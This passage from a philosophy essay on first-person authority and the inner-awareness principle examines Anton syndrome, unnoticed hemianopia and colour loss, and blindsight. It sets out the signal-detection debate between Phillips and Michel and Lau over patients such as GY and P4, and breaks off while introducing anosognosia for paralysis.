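The case threatens first-person authority more than it threatens the principle. The claim "I see scissors" is partly about scissors, and nobody has special authority about what is on a table, so a mistake about that leaves first-person authority intact. On the imagery reading, H.S. was still right that something visual was going on in her mind, and a listener could safely have accepted that much. But she was wrong about whether she was seeing or imagining. People ordinarily take themselves to know this without evidence, so even on this reading she lost part of the authority we grant one another.

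On Macpherson's reading, the patient was wrong about whether she was having a visual experience at all, and sincere speakers are supposed to be hardest to challenge on questions of that kind. Macpherson calls her state a pseudo-judgement rather than a judgement, but a listener hears only her words, and either state can produce the same words. Macpherson can therefore hold that people who do have the experiences they report know that they have them, but this gives a listener no reason to take a particular speaker at their word.

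Such errors are rare, which in most conversations gives us reason to presume that people are right about their experiences. Anton syndrome does not undermine that general presumption, because it follows serious brain damage and a doctor can detect it with a fan and a comb. The error may also be confined to one kind of experience. Anton's patient was right about her difficulty with words, and H.S.'s mistakes about sight are no evidence that she was wrong about what she heard. Bayne takes the selectivity of anosognosia as some support for the view that there is no single faculty of introspection, and that people introspect their visual experiences partly with the machinery that produces them. If so, damage to the visual system could take away both a patient's sight and their ability to notice that it has gone, but leave the rest of their self-knowledge intact.

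## Losing half the visual field, or colour, without noticing

Anton syndrome is rare, but many people fail to notice a smaller loss of sight, and some of them have no brain damage. A stroke in one occipital lobe can cause hemianopia, blindness in half of the visual field. After a stroke on the right, for example, a person may see nothing to the left of the point they are looking at, whichever eye they use. Many patients do not mention the loss even when a doctor asks about it. Unlike H.S., they rarely describe things that are not there, and they often accept the loss once a doctor has mapped it with a test. Some patients, though, remain unaware of it for months despite such demonstrations.

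### How common unnoticed loss is

In the six studies that Michel and colleagues compare, the share of patients with hemianopia who are unaware of it ranges from 19% to 88%. Timing may explain part of this range. The 19% figure comes from patients tested within a week of their stroke. In a study where patients were tested within 24 hours, 62% were unaware, even though people with psychiatric disorders or dementia had been excluded. The choice of patients probably matters too. The 88% figure comes from a study of people with right-hemisphere damage, and unawareness may be more common after damage on that side. Klingbeil, Mühlig and colleagues (2024), in *Undoubtedly unaware of homonymous hemianopia*, found that 12 of 29 patients were unaware of their loss, and all 12 had damage on the right.

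Researchers also count different things. *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss*, a systematic review, cites a group of 479 patients with visual field loss, 16% of whom did not complain of it. But someone can notice a loss without complaining, or complain only because a nurse pointed it out.

Eye disease can also cause vision loss that people don't notice, without a stroke. Age-related macular degeneration damages the centre of the retina and can leave a blind area in the middle of a person's view. Fletcher, Schuchard and Walker, in *Patient Awareness Of Binocular Central Scotomas In AMD*, questioned 153 patients before any testing could alert them to a blind area. With both eyes open, 134 had a blind area near the centre, and 75 of these (56%) were completely unaware of it. They knew their sight was bad, but they saw no hole in it and could not recall things disappearing. The largest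 blind areas were 30 degrees across, which Michel and colleagues compare to a hand held at arm's length, though the densest kind averaged under 9 degrees.

The other 59 patients had noticed things disappear, most often letters that vanished and came back while they were reading. One was trying to step on a cockroach when it ran into the blind area, and had to wait for it to come out. Only two patients had ever glimpsed the gap itself, each for a moment after waking. So almost everyone who knew about the gap had learned of it because objects disappeared.

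Glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, usually develops over 10 to 15 years. Michel and colleagues cite an estimate that only half of people with open-angle glaucoma know they have it. This is weaker evidence, because people who don't know they have the disease may not yet have lost much of their sight.

People can also lose colour without noticing. von Arx, Müri and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for cerebral achromatopsia*, followed a man who had lost his colour vision through brain damage. He was unaware of this, although recordings of his eye movements showed he was very bad at using colour in everyday tasks. When the examiners presented coloured objects, he said they were all greyish. When they confronted him with the loss, he was astonished and blamed poor lighting. They asked whether he had found it difficult to eat colourless food, and he said not at all. "You just know what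 color your food is," he explained, giving the example that spinach is just green.

### What it takes to notice a loss

Peli, Goldstein and Jung (2023) point out in *The Invisibility of Scotomas I* that when someone loses part of their visual field, the blind area and whatever falls inside it are usually invisible to them, but most simulations wrongly show a dark patch there. In the same way, you see nothing behind your head, not even blackness.

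If the loss does not look like anything, people have to find out about it in some other way. The neurologist D. N. Levine, who is not the philosopher who reviewed Kriegel's book, proposed in 1990 that visual losses are not immediately obvious and that patients must discover them by inference. Michel and colleagues develop this idea into an account with three steps:

1. The brain forms an expectation of what normal vision would supply.
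2. It compares this expectation with the signal that actually arrives, and a mismatch produces an error signal.
3. The person weighs the error signal against what they already believe about their sight, and judges that something is wrong with it.

Without an error signal, people go on believing that their sight is fine. Michel and colleagues sum this up as "no news is good news". They suggest different patients as examples of failure at each of the three steps in this process.

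Patients may fail to notice hemianopia because they no longer expect to see what is missing. A patient may try to tell whether their sight has changed by recalling how things used to look. But remembering a view probably uses some of the same visual areas that the stroke damaged, so the remembered view may have the same gap as the present one. The man who lost his colour vision may have had a similar problem, since he still knew that spinach is green but may have been unable to picture the colour. In slow eye diseases the brain is intact, but expectations may adapt to each small loss until poor sight seems normal. Healthy people likewise overlook a large change in a scene if it happens gradually enough.

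The comparison can fail if something replaces the missing signal. On the imagery reading of Anton syndrome, a patient like H.S. produces visual images and mistakes them for sight. The images match what the patient expects to see, so no error signal arises.

The judgement may fail in a few unusual patients with Anton syndrome, who are blind because of damage to the pathways to the visual cortex. They also have damage to the prefrontal cortex, which helps people monitor their own performance. These patients might generate an error signal but be unable to revise their beliefs in response. Michel and colleagues admit that the cases are very rare and hard to interpret.

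Klingbeil and colleagues tested judgement more systematically, giving their patients riddles in which five successive clues narrowed down a target word. After each clue, the patients guessed the word and rated their confidence. Those who were unaware of their hemianopia were more confident than aware patients and healthy controls after the first two clues, when the answer was still very uncertain. They did not differ significantly from the aware patients in memory, mental flexibility or overall cognitive impairment. Someone who trusts first guesses too readily may also be too quick to assume that their sight is normal. The overconfidence could have existed before the stroke or resulted from it.

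These findings make it harder to explain unawareness of hemianopia by the expectation step alone. Damage to the left visual cortex should remove expectations about the right half of the field just as effectively, yet none of the 12 unaware patients had damage on the left. With so few patients, this could partly be chance, but it suggests that a lost expectation usually causes unawareness only in combination with something else.

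Inattention does not explain every case in which people are unaware of their visual loss. Damage to the right hemisphere often causes neglect, in which people fail to notice or respond to things on one side. But some patients with neglect know about their hemianopia, and some without neglect are unaware of it. Some unaware patients even turn their head and eyes more often towards the blind side, which would be surprising if they were ignoring it. Neglect of one side also does not explain why someone fails to notice a loss of colour or a gap in the middle of their view.

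### Why a partial loss may be easier to notice

Michel and colleagues' account makes the surprising prediction that people should notice a partial loss more easily than a complete one. If part of the damaged visual system still works, it can form an expectation, and the poor signal will fall short of it. If nothing is left, there may be no expectation to compare the signal with.

The man who lost his colour vision fits the prediction. As his colour vision steadily improved over two months, he became more and more aware that something was wrong with it. It stopped seeming odd to him only when it was almost normal. Von Arx and colleagues suggest that the same brain region was responsible for both the colour loss and his failure to notice it, and that noticing a loss of colour may depend on what remains of the damaged colour centre. Similarly, several patients with Anton syndrome realised they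 had been blind when they regained part of their sight.

Other explanations fit these recoveries too. The man took colour tests repeatedly during the two months, and Michel and colleagues note that patients often discover a loss by failing tests they expected to pass. Judgement may also improve along with sight as the brain recovers from a stroke. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare patients whose vision recovers with patients who receive the same tests and information but whose vision does not recover.

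Most people who go completely blind through occipital damage know it, while many who lose half their visual field don't notice, which seems to be the reverse of what the account predicts. The prediction is more plausible if "partial" means that some function survives in the damaged part of the system, rather than that the loss covers only part of the field, since someone with hemianopia may have no vision at all in the affected half. People who are completely blind also experience many more failures from which they can infer their blindness.

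Fletcher and colleagues found that among people with macular degeneration, the size of the blind area did not predict who was aware of it. This is evidence against the common-sense idea that bigger losses are easier to notice, but it doesn't support the idea that they are harder to notice. The study is not a direct test, because macular degeneration leaves the visual cortex intact and able to form expectations.

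### Lesions, memory and confidence

Strokes that cause unawareness damage many different parts of the brain. In *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia*, the lesion study described earlier, Kletenik and colleagues looked for a network that these parts share. They took the damaged locations from published cases and used brain scans of 1,000 healthy people to find which regions are normally active in step with each one. Unawareness of weakness involved connections to the insula and the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movement, among other regions. Unawareness of visual loss involved a different set. Both involved connections to memory-related regions, the hippocampus and the precuneus.

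Kletenik explained in Medical Xpress (2023) that memory might matter because recognising a loss requires a person to compare what they see now with stored information and update their view of what they can do. This fits the expectation step well, but the same regions could support other explanations. Michel and colleagues themselves connect the hippocampus with hallucinations and the precuneus with judgements about one's own memory. The rival study, *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex*, emphasised disconnected attention regions. In Klingbeil and colleagues' study, the unaware patients did not have significantly worse memories than the aware ones. The lesion study is also not an independent test of the three-step account, since it appeared earlier and Kletenik co-wrote the account.

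A later experiment bears on the judgement step, although it had a different purpose. In *Metacognition for orientation discrimination*, Cavanaugh, Goris and colleagues (2025) studied seven stroke patients who had practised visual tasks in their blind field. After training, four could judge the orientation of a pattern there and reported high confidence on about 49% of trials. The other three performed near chance and reported high confidence on only 6%. In a statistical model, the quality of these confidence judgements did not differ significantly from that of judgements in the patients' intact field.

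An occipital stroke can therefore leave the judgement step working, as the account implies for patients whose main fault lies earlier. The three patients near chance received little or no useful signal, but they did not assume that all was well. The task may have led them to expect something to see, which everyday life seldom does for a blind area. The experiment is still little help in explaining how people come to be unaware of their blindness, because being unsure of one answer is different from realising that half of your visual field has gone. The patients also presumably knew about their blindness already, since they were 6 to 26 months past their strokes and in training for their blind field.

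### Missing an absence and misjudging an experience

Michel and colleagues conclude from these cases that self-knowledge is inferential. On their view, people often learn about a visual loss by finding out what they can and cannot do, as the patient who lost sight of the cockroach did. On the view they oppose, introspection turns an experience directly into a belief about it, so a drastic change in experience should be obvious.

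A defender of inner awareness can reply that failing to notice a missing experience is different from being wrong about an experience one has. When a person stops experiencing colour, they have no colour experience left to be aware of, and they can notice the change only by remembering what came before. The inner-awareness principle is therefore consistent with all these cases. The man who called everything greyish may even have described his current experience correctly, though he was wrong about why things looked that way.

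Michel and colleagues' account is compatible with this reply. They say that to notice a change, a person needs access to current perceptual states, as well as memory, comparison and inference. Their explanation of how people get from that access to knowledge of a loss does not show that the access itself is inferential.

The reply works less well for claims about the whole of a person's current experience. Suppose a patient with hemianopia says, "I have a full view of the room." This claim does not depend on memory, and on the natural interpretation it is false. A defender can say that inner awareness makes people aware of each experience they have but not of where their experience stops. That is plausible, since nobody sees an edge where their visual field ends. But inner awareness then explains much less of first-person authority than it seemed to, because people feel as sure that nothing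 is missing as they do about what is there.

People may be better judges of what is present. Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, argue that people's intuitions about how their experience relates to their abilities are more accurate than sceptics claim. They cite evidence that people notice their vision getting less sharp away from the centre, provided researchers ask during the task. In another experiment, people looking at several faces at once detected the removal of coarse detail but not of fine detail. Kim and Chong suggest that people in such situations are only partially aware of each face. If so, those who missed the change may have experienced little of the fine detail before it was removed.

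Michel and colleagues suggest that consciousness may seem continuous partly because people don't notice the gaps in it when they introspect. Inner awareness could seem constant for the same reason. A person who briefly lacked it would probably not notice, so the impression that it is always there is weak evidence that it is. Dignāga's argument from memory does not depend on that impression, but it faces the problem of forgotten experiences described earlier.

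These errors matter more to a listener than those in Anton syndrome, because they are common and the people who make them are often lucid and reasonable. Fletcher and colleagues warn doctors not to depend on patients to report blind areas. In a reading test, patients who were unaware of their blind areas averaged 5.4 errors per 16 items, compared with 3.3 for those with some awareness and 1.0 for those without a blind area. A listener usually has good reason to accept "that looks grey to me", but much less reason to accept "I'm not missing anything".

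The defender's reply also assumes that the experience is missing, which is not always certain. Carota and Calabrese (2013), in *The achromatic 'philosophical zombie'*, describe a patient with lasting colour loss after strokes in both occipital lobes. The patient still recognised colours more often than chance, and was more confident when more accurate. The patient may process colour without experiencing it, as the title suggests, or may have a weak experience of colour that standard tests miss.

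## Blindsight: accurate guesses about things reported as unseen

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex respond correctly to things they say they cannot see, an ability called blindsight. The patient who had lost colour but still recognised colours more often than chance did something similar, but most of the evidence comes from people who are blind in half of their visual field and know it. They deny seeing a line or a flash that they have just guessed correctly. Their denial is true if the vision behind the guess is unconscious. If that vision is a faint conscious experience, the denial is false, and only a case of that kind could refute the inner-awareness principle.

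### DB, GY and forced-choice testing

Weiskrantz and colleagues described the patient DB in 1974. DB had a lesion in the right primary visual cortex and said he saw nothing in the left half of his visual field. When the researchers made him guess, he could distinguish between lines at different angles and between an X and an O. Weiskrantz later decided that these guesses did not show an ability to recognise shapes. When two figures had parts with matching orientations, DB's guesses fell to chance, and he could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides. Spared islands of visual cortex may have helped him, and metal clips in his brain have prevented researchers from mapping the lesion carefully enough to rule this out.

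The patient GY has taken part in more experiments than any other. When he was eight, a traffic accident caused bleeding that destroyed his left primary visual cortex, except for a small part that serves the centre of gaze. He lost his vision to the right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) reviews decades of experiments on both men. In some conditions, GY makes almost no errors when saying which way a stimulus in his blind field is moving.

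These experiments rely on forced choice, in which the patient has to pick an answer even if it feels like a guess. The experimenter may show a line and ask whether it was horizontal or vertical. In a two-interval test, tones mark two short periods, a stimulus appears in only one, and the patient has to say which. Someone who detects nothing will be right about half the time.

Willis, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia*, gave two-interval tests to 39 patients with damage to the primary visual cortex and classed 20 of them as having blindsight. Damage to an area that processes motion predicted how well patients performed, as did damage to part of the fibres that carry visual signals to the cortex, but the amount of damage to the primary visual cortex did not. Willis and colleagues counted any performance above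 chance as blindsight, whether or not the patient was aware of the stimulus, so we cannot infer from the figure of 20 how common unconscious vision is.

### Seeing nothing and sensing something

Weiskrantz distinguished two types of blindsight. In type 1, the person reports no awareness of the stimulus at all. In type 2, they feel that something happened but deny seeing it. The same patient can show both, depending on the stimulus. GY often reports awareness of fast, high-contrast movement, which he has compared to "a black shadow moving on a black background" and to a mouse under a blanket. Another of Weiskrantz's patients, EY, could reach for a light but said that it looked "like nothing at all", although he had an impression that something was there.

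Patients in the type 2 condition are clearly aware of something, but it may not be a visual experience. Brogaard and Gatzia, in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, argue that this awareness is indirect and lacks the felt character of conscious vision. A stimulus may make the patient's eyes move, and the patient may have learned what the sensation of that movement usually means. EY's impression would then be like feeling a tug on a fishing line and knowing there is a fish without seeing it.

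Type 2 blindsight is not a counterexample to the inner-awareness principle, because these patients are aware of whatever experience they have. Type 1 is the harder case, and the dispute there is about how to interpret patients' answer of "no" when they are asked whether they were aware of anything.

### How caution can hide a signal

Signal detection theory is a mathematical model of how people decide whether something was there. It treats the brain's response on each trial as a single number. When nothing appears, the number still varies at random. This variation is called noise, and by convention its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. When a faint stimulus appears, the number varies by the same amount around a higher average. The gap between the two averages is the person's sensitivity, written d′. The person says "yes" when the number reaches a threshold called the response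 criterion, and "no" otherwise.

Suppose that sensitivity is 1.5 and the person sets the criterion at 3.4.

- **Yes or no.** On a trial with a stimulus, the number has to exceed its own average by 3.4 − 1.5 = 1.9 standard deviations to produce a "yes". This happens on about 3% of trials. On a blank trial it has to exceed its average by 3.4, which happens about once in 3,000 trials.
- **Which interval?** The person compares the numbers from the two intervals and picks the larger. The difference between them is 1.5 on average. Because both numbers vary, the standard deviation of the difference is √2, or about 1.41. The person is right whenever the difference favours the correct interval, which happens on about 86% of trials.

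So someone can deny seeing the stimulus on 97 trials out of 100 and still choose the correct interval on 86 out of 100, using the same signal for both tasks. The criterion does not affect the two-interval test, because the person only has to compare the intervals.

In 1998, Azzopardi and Cowey found that GY's criterion was close to neutral in a two-interval test but 1.867 in a yes/no test, measured from the midpoint between the noise and signal averages. If his sensitivity were 1.5, the yes/no criterion would lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the noise average, and he would say "yes" to about 13% of stimuli. GY was therefore very cautious in the yes/no test, though less so than the person in the example.

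The mathematics does not settle whether patients experience what they deny seeing. The number stands for a signal in the brain, and the model is the same whether a weak signal amounts to a faint experience or to none.

### The case for degraded conscious vision

Phillips argues that blindsight is conscious vision, severely reduced and different in kind from ordinary sight, and that patients deny it because they have a strict criterion for saying they saw something. If this is right, patients should acknowledge more experience when something lowers their criterion, such as a different question. They should also report awareness more often in the conditions where they perform better, as long as their criterion stays the same.

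Stoerig and Barth provided evidence for the first prediction in 2001. They flashed a bright white spot at many places in GY's visual field. When they told him to press a key if he *saw* something, he hardly responded to spots on his blind side. When they told him to press it if he was *aware* of something, he responded to the same spots across large parts of that side.

The response options patients are given also affect the results. In 2016, Mazzi and colleagues tested a patient called SL, first asking her to say whether she had seen the stimulus or guessed. Later they offered four options, from no experience to clear experience. Some of the trials she would have called guesses turned out to involve a weak experience. When she reported no experience, her answers about the stimulus were no better than chance.

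For the second prediction, Phillips cites a 1998 study in which Zeki and ffytche tested GY's judgements of motion in blocks of 50 trials. In most blocks, GY either reported awareness and did well, or reported none and performed at chance. But in a cluster of blocks he reported no awareness and still did better than chance. These are the blocks that matter for type 1 blindsight, and Phillips has to explain them separately. He mentions a suggestion that GY had become bored or tired and stopped reporting faint experiences.

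If GY has experiences in his blind field, they must be very strange. In one experiment he could tell a red patch from a green one almost perfectly. He could no longer do it when the experimenters uncovered the patch slowly, or had him keep his eyes closed until it was on the screen. He seems to have relied on how strongly the patch's sudden appearance stood out, not on its colour. Phillips thinks GY's experience may consist of little more than one place seeming different from its surroundings. Someone who sees normally in the other half of their visual field might well refuse to call that seeing.

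Phillips also suggests social reasons for GY's caution. GY has thought of himself as blind on the right since childhood. Laboratories around the world have flown him in, he reads the research about himself, and his scientific importance depends largely on the belief that he performs without awareness. These pressures could plausibly make him reluctant to report awareness in general, but nobody has measured their effect, and they are a weaker explanation of why he reports awareness of some stimuli and not others.

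### Matched performance and GY's bets

In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau (2021) accept that patients are aware of some stimuli in the blind field. They base their case on static or slow stimuli with low contrast, for which GY reports little or no awareness. They add that a patient who is aware only that *something* appeared has no basis for knowing that it was vertical, so an experience could explain a correct answer about orientation only if it included the orientation. They also note that SL performed at chance in four of her five tasks, although she reported awareness on more than half of the trials. Her reports were therefore a poor guide to whether she could identify the feature in question.

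Their main evidence is a 2011 experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who weakened the stimuli on GY's good side until he discriminated equally well on both sides. He then reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. At the worked example's sensitivity of 1.5, a "yes" rate of 43% would put the criterion at about 1.7, and a rate of 3% would put it at about 3.4. If caution alone explained the difference, GY would have had to be about twice as strict on the blind side as on the good side during a single experiment. Michel and Lau note that people with normal sight find it hard to keep different criteria for different places.

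Phillips replies that equal performance does not imply equal experience. A colour-blind driver may know that a traffic light means stop from the lamp's position, while someone who cannot recognise shapes may know it from the colour. They do equally well, but their experiences differ. If stimuli in GY's blind field look odd to him, he might naturally apply a stricter standard to them. This is a good answer to the claim that matching performance isolates awareness, but the gap it has to explain is very large. Michel and Lau also object that GY's reports change within the blind field when researchers just move the stimulus, and they ask why an experience should be less visual in one place than in another.

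In the same experiment, GY bet money on his answers. He bet high as often on the blind side as on the good side, so he was not generally timid about his blind field. But on the blind side, his high bets were less likely to fall on his correct answers. Michel and Lau conclude that he knew he was doing well overall but could not tell which individual answers were right.

The bets are good evidence that GY was not simply being cautious, but weaker evidence that he had no experience, since a person might see a stimulus faintly and still judge poorly whether they had identified it. Information can also fade between the answer and the bet. Phillips points out that GY's bets still seem to have tracked his accuracy better than chance, and that betting on every answer would have been at least as profitable as any other strategy, so the bets may not reveal much about what GY noticed.

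Michel and Lau also argue that if GY merely had unfamiliar experiences, he should have learned to use them after years of practice. But his failure to do so may be particular to him. In the experiment by Cavanaugh and colleagues described earlier, stroke patients who had trained in their blind field judged their own accuracy there about as well as in their intact field.

### Why detection and choice come apart for static stimuli

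A strict criterion lowers the number of "yes" answers but leaves sensitivity unchanged. Researchers can therefore estimate sensitivity from a yes/no test by comparing how often a person says "yes" with and without a stimulus. They can also estimate it from a two-interval test, after correcting for the √2 advantage of having two intervals to compare. If caution fully explains blindsight, the two estimates should agree.

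For moving stimuli they did agree, as Phillips's account predicts. But for static striped patterns, Azzopardi and Cowey found that GY was more sensitive in the two-interval test, although the rule held in his good field. This suggests that he could use some information to choose between intervals but not to detect a single stimulus.

Azzopardi and Cowey themselves proposed an explanation that needs only one signal, which is that GY's criterion may have shifted from trial to trial. A shifting criterion adds variation to the yes/no answers, which makes sensitivity look lower than it is. If his true sensitivity were 1.5 and his criterion varied as much as the noise does, the yes/no test would give an estimate of about 1.06. The shifts would not affect the two-interval test.

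Phillips disagrees with Michel and Lau about why the criterion would shift only for static stimuli. He thinks that people keep a criterion steady by drawing on past experience with similar stimuli. GY has little past experience with stimuli in his blind field because he does not use that field in everyday life, except perhaps to notice movement. Michel and Lau find this possible but speculative, because there is no evidence that GY uses movement there any more than he uses static things. They propose instead that he is conscious of moving stimuli and can tie his criterion to that experience, but has no conscious experience of static stimuli to tie it to. Neither explanation has been tested directly, so the mismatch does not show which is correct.

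Brogaard and Gatzia argue that worries about a strict criterion are unfounded when researchers use two-interval tests, which control for it. These tests do control for the criterion when measuring sensitivity, but nobody in this dispute doubts that GY can pick out the right interval. They disagree about whether he experienced the stimulus when he did so, and the evidence that he didn't still comes from reports that depend on a criterion.

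### A criterion for experience and a criterion for reports

Michel and Lau's deeper objection is that a strict criterion may affect what a person experiences, not only what they report. As you read this, neurons in your brain that respond to elephants may be firing occasionally, but you presumably do not have a faint experience of an elephant. They infer that sensory activity may have to reach a certain level before it produces any experience. They call this level the perceptual criterion and distinguish it from the response criterion, which governs what a person says. On this view, patients with blindsight say "no" because their perceptual criterion has become too strict, so signals strong enough to guide a guess produce no experience for them to report.

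Phillips doubts that there are two criteria and thinks his account is simpler because it needs only one. He adds that GY's answers change with the wording of the question, and a new instruction more plausibly changes what someone is willing to say than what they see.

Michel and Lau offer independent evidence for a perceptual criterion, and such evidence matters more than simplicity. In one experiment, researchers altered neural activity in the primary visual cortex of mice on trials the mice could not predict. This shifted the animals' measured criterion with little effect on their sensitivity, and the mice probably could not have changed their decision strategy so quickly. A measured criterion can therefore depend on sensory processing. But the experiment does not show whether the mice's experience changed, or which kind of criterion explains GY's answers.

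GY's denials may well have both sources. The change from "see" to "aware" is hard to explain unless he sometimes notices something, visual or not, that he would not say he "sees". There is much less reason to credit him with an experience of static stimuli when he denies being aware of them however the question is worded. Peters, Ro and Lau (2016) point out in *Who's afraid of response bias?* that people who say they did not see a stimulus may mean that they saw it poorly compared with other things, and GY can always compare a stimulus with what he sees on his good side.

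### Patients tested since 2025

Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of awareness that do not depend on what patients say. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, they measured pupil size, blinks and tiny eye movements in eight people with damage to the visual pathways in the brain. The patients kept their eyes on a central cross while patterns appeared for three seconds on their sighted or blind side. They had to press a key whenever they saw or sensed a red pattern. Afterwards they described anything they had noticed.

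Four patients often reported seeing or sensing something on the blind side, and as a group their eyes responded to the patterns there, though more weakly than on the sighted side. The other four rarely reported anything, and as a group their eyes showed no response. But when the researchers trained a computer program to detect from the eyes whether a pattern had appeared on a given trial, it did not do reliably better than chance for the blind side in either group, although it did better for the patients who reported awareness than for the others.

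One of the eight, a man called P4, detected every red pattern on his sighted side and none on his blind side. But his eyes responded to patterns on the blind side, so the researchers interviewed him. He said he sometimes felt "movement" or "vibration" there, or a kind of static noise. He had not reported these sensations because he thought they occurred at random and had nothing to do with the task.

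The researchers then told him to press a key whenever he had such a sensation, whatever he thought had caused it. He now responded to 54% of the red patterns on his blind side and never responded when there was none. He also had to say which way up each pattern was, and he was right on 34 of 54 responses, slightly but significantly better than chance. He was surprised when he learned the results.

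P4's case supports Phillips's view that a patient can have an experience while flatly denying it. A researcher who had stopped after the first test would have recorded complete blindness on that side. But the case also illustrates Michel and Lau's objection. P4 felt movement, yet he said he judged the orientation by "instinct" or an "inspired guess". The feeling of movement explains how he knew that something had appeared, but his knowledge of its orientation may still have been unconscious.

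One woman, P5, showed the reverse pattern. She reported seeing something on her blind side only about a dozen times, but her blinks and small eye movements responded to patterns there much as they did on her sighted side. Kronemer and colleagues think these responses may reflect unconscious processing, but they cannot rule out an experience that she did not report. Eye measurements can therefore help identify patients who should be questioned more carefully, but they cannot replace the patients' answers.

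Animals cannot answer such questions. Sepe, Panormita and colleagues (2026), in *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*, tested two monkeys three to four weeks after damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. When a target appeared on the blind side without warning, the monkeys rarely looked towards it. When the central dot vanished as a cue at the moment the target appeared, they moved their eyes to that side more often, though usually late or at first in the wrong direction. The cue may have made them readier to act on a weak signal, or simply readier to look. It is hard to tell which, because every trial with a cue also had a target, so there is no record of where the monkeys would have looked after a cue with no target.

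Kim and Chong apply their idea of partial awareness to blindsight and conclude that earlier studies may have exaggerated how much patients do without awareness, though they do not deny that unconscious vision occurs.

More recently, Phillips has argued in *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science* that better experiments won't end the dispute. Phillips imagines a future in which every laboratory uses graded scales, blank trials and enough trials to detect weak sensitivity. Researchers would agree that some cases once called unconscious involve weak experience. But they would still find people who perform above chance and report nothing, and they would still disagree about whether a signal below the criterion is an experience. Phillips thinks this calls for better theory. The case of P4 shows that better questions can still settle some cases, but it gives no reason to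 expect them to settle all.

### What unreported awareness would look like

If the vision in type 1 blindsight is unconscious, it is compatible with the inner-awareness principle. In that case the patients also keep their first-person authority, because they are right that they experience nothing. Higher-order theorists also use blindsight, along with other evidence from lesions, to argue that visual processing alone is not enough for experience.

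If Phillips is right, the patients have experiences that they deny having. These experiences would give critics of the principle a counterexample only if the patients also lacked background awareness of them.

Most of Phillips's explanations suggest that the patients are aware of their experiences. Boredom, loyalty to researchers and a strict understanding of "see" are all reasons patients might not mention an experience they could have mentioned. His best evidence that patients have experiences also consists largely of what they say when asked in a different way, which is equally good evidence that they are aware of them. If patients report no experience however they are asked, the only remaining evidence is their correct guesses, which a defender of the principle can attribute to unconscious vision.

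But a defender should not assume an unreported inner awareness whenever it is convenient. There are several ways to look for it.

An investigator can ask about any sensation and check the answers against blank trials, as Kronemer and colleagues did. P4's sensations matched the patterns too well to be random. He had already described them in the interview, before he received the new instruction, and he could hardly have remembered them if he had been wholly unaware of them when they occurred. This is evidence against the possibility that the instruction created his awareness by drawing his attention to the blind side. The reasoning applies Dignāga's argument from memory to a single patient, though the interviewer's questions may have shaped what P4 recalled.

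Another way is to ask the patient what the experience is like. Stoerig and Barth showed GY moving patterns on his good side until he found one that matched what he was aware of on the blind side. To do this, he had to be aware of how the stimulus on the blind side appeared to him, not just respond to it. He found no match for static stimuli. So there is fairly good evidence that he has inner awareness of something when he detects movement, but little evidence of awareness or experience when a pattern stays still.

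Confidence is a less certain sign of awareness. If GY had consistently bet high when he was right and low when he was wrong, he might have been drawing on an awareness of his experience, but his brain might also have tracked its own reliability unconsciously. A failure to bet this way might reflect poor judgement about an experience he was aware of.

To refute the principle, an investigator would need a patient who had an experience despite negative results on all these tests. Correct guesses alone could not establish that experience. Although this does not prove the principle, it means that current blindsight tests can reveal inner awareness that patients had not reported, but researchers have no agreed way to use them to show an experience without inner awareness.

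### The man who named faces and said he was blind

In 1991, Hartmann and colleagues described a man with "inverse Anton's syndrome" who may come closer to a counterexample. He could name famous faces, but he insisted that he was blind and named them by feel.

His abilities were very different from GY's. GY apparently cannot recognise shapes or colours in his blind field, and his successes may depend on sudden changes that stand out. Naming a famous face takes more than that. It requires detailed vision, which in almost everyone else comes with conscious sight. This gives us a reason, independent of the man's reports and of the inner-awareness principle, to think he had visual experience. The reason is not conclusive, since a defender of the principle can say that brain damage separated detailed vision from conscious sight.

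Phillips's explanation of GY's denials also fits this man less well. A person may hesitate to call a vague impression of change "seeing", but someone who experienced a face clearly enough to recognise it would have little reason to hesitate. If the man did have ordinary visual experiences, his error probably came from how he judged his own mind rather than from a strict criterion for "seeing".

Even so, he may have been aware of the experiences he misjudged. When he said he identified things by feel, he could have been describing a visual experience he no longer recognised as visual. P4 used similar words for sensations he was certainly aware of. Or he could have been explaining how he arrived at a name that had just come to mind, with no awareness of any experience behind it.

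Questions about the details could help separate these possibilities. If a patient could say which side of a face was in shadow, or adjust a picture until it matched what he "felt", while still denying that he saw anything, that would suggest he was aware of a visual experience but mistaken about what it was. If he could produce only the name, unconscious recognition would be more likely. If he could describe the face in full but had no sense, however vague, of anything appearing to him, critics of the principle would have their best case so far, though its defenders could still reply that he described the face without experiencing it.

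## Anosognosia for paralysis: patients who say they can move

Some people with a paralysed arm say they can move it, and some say they have just done so. C.C., an 80-year-old woman whose left side was paralysed after a stroke in the right half of her brain, told an examiner that she could move her left arm. The examiner held up a finger where C.C. could see it and asked her to touch it with her left hand. C.C. did not move, but said that she had touched it. When asked to clap, she first objected that she was not at the theatre. Then she moved her right hand as if it were striking the left one, and seemed perfectly satisfied. When the examiner remarked that there had been no sound, C.C. replied, "I never make any noise." Bayne quotes the conversation in *Anosognosia, Schizophrenia, and Multiplicity*.

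In 1914 the neurologist Joseph Babinski described two patients with left hemiplegia, paralysis of the left side of the body, who did not know, or seemed not to know, that they had it. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, a systematic review, recounts that he coined the word "anosognosia" for their condition. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, adds that Babinski already saw two possible explanations, that the patients lacked knowledge of the paralysis or that they had a motive for denying it.

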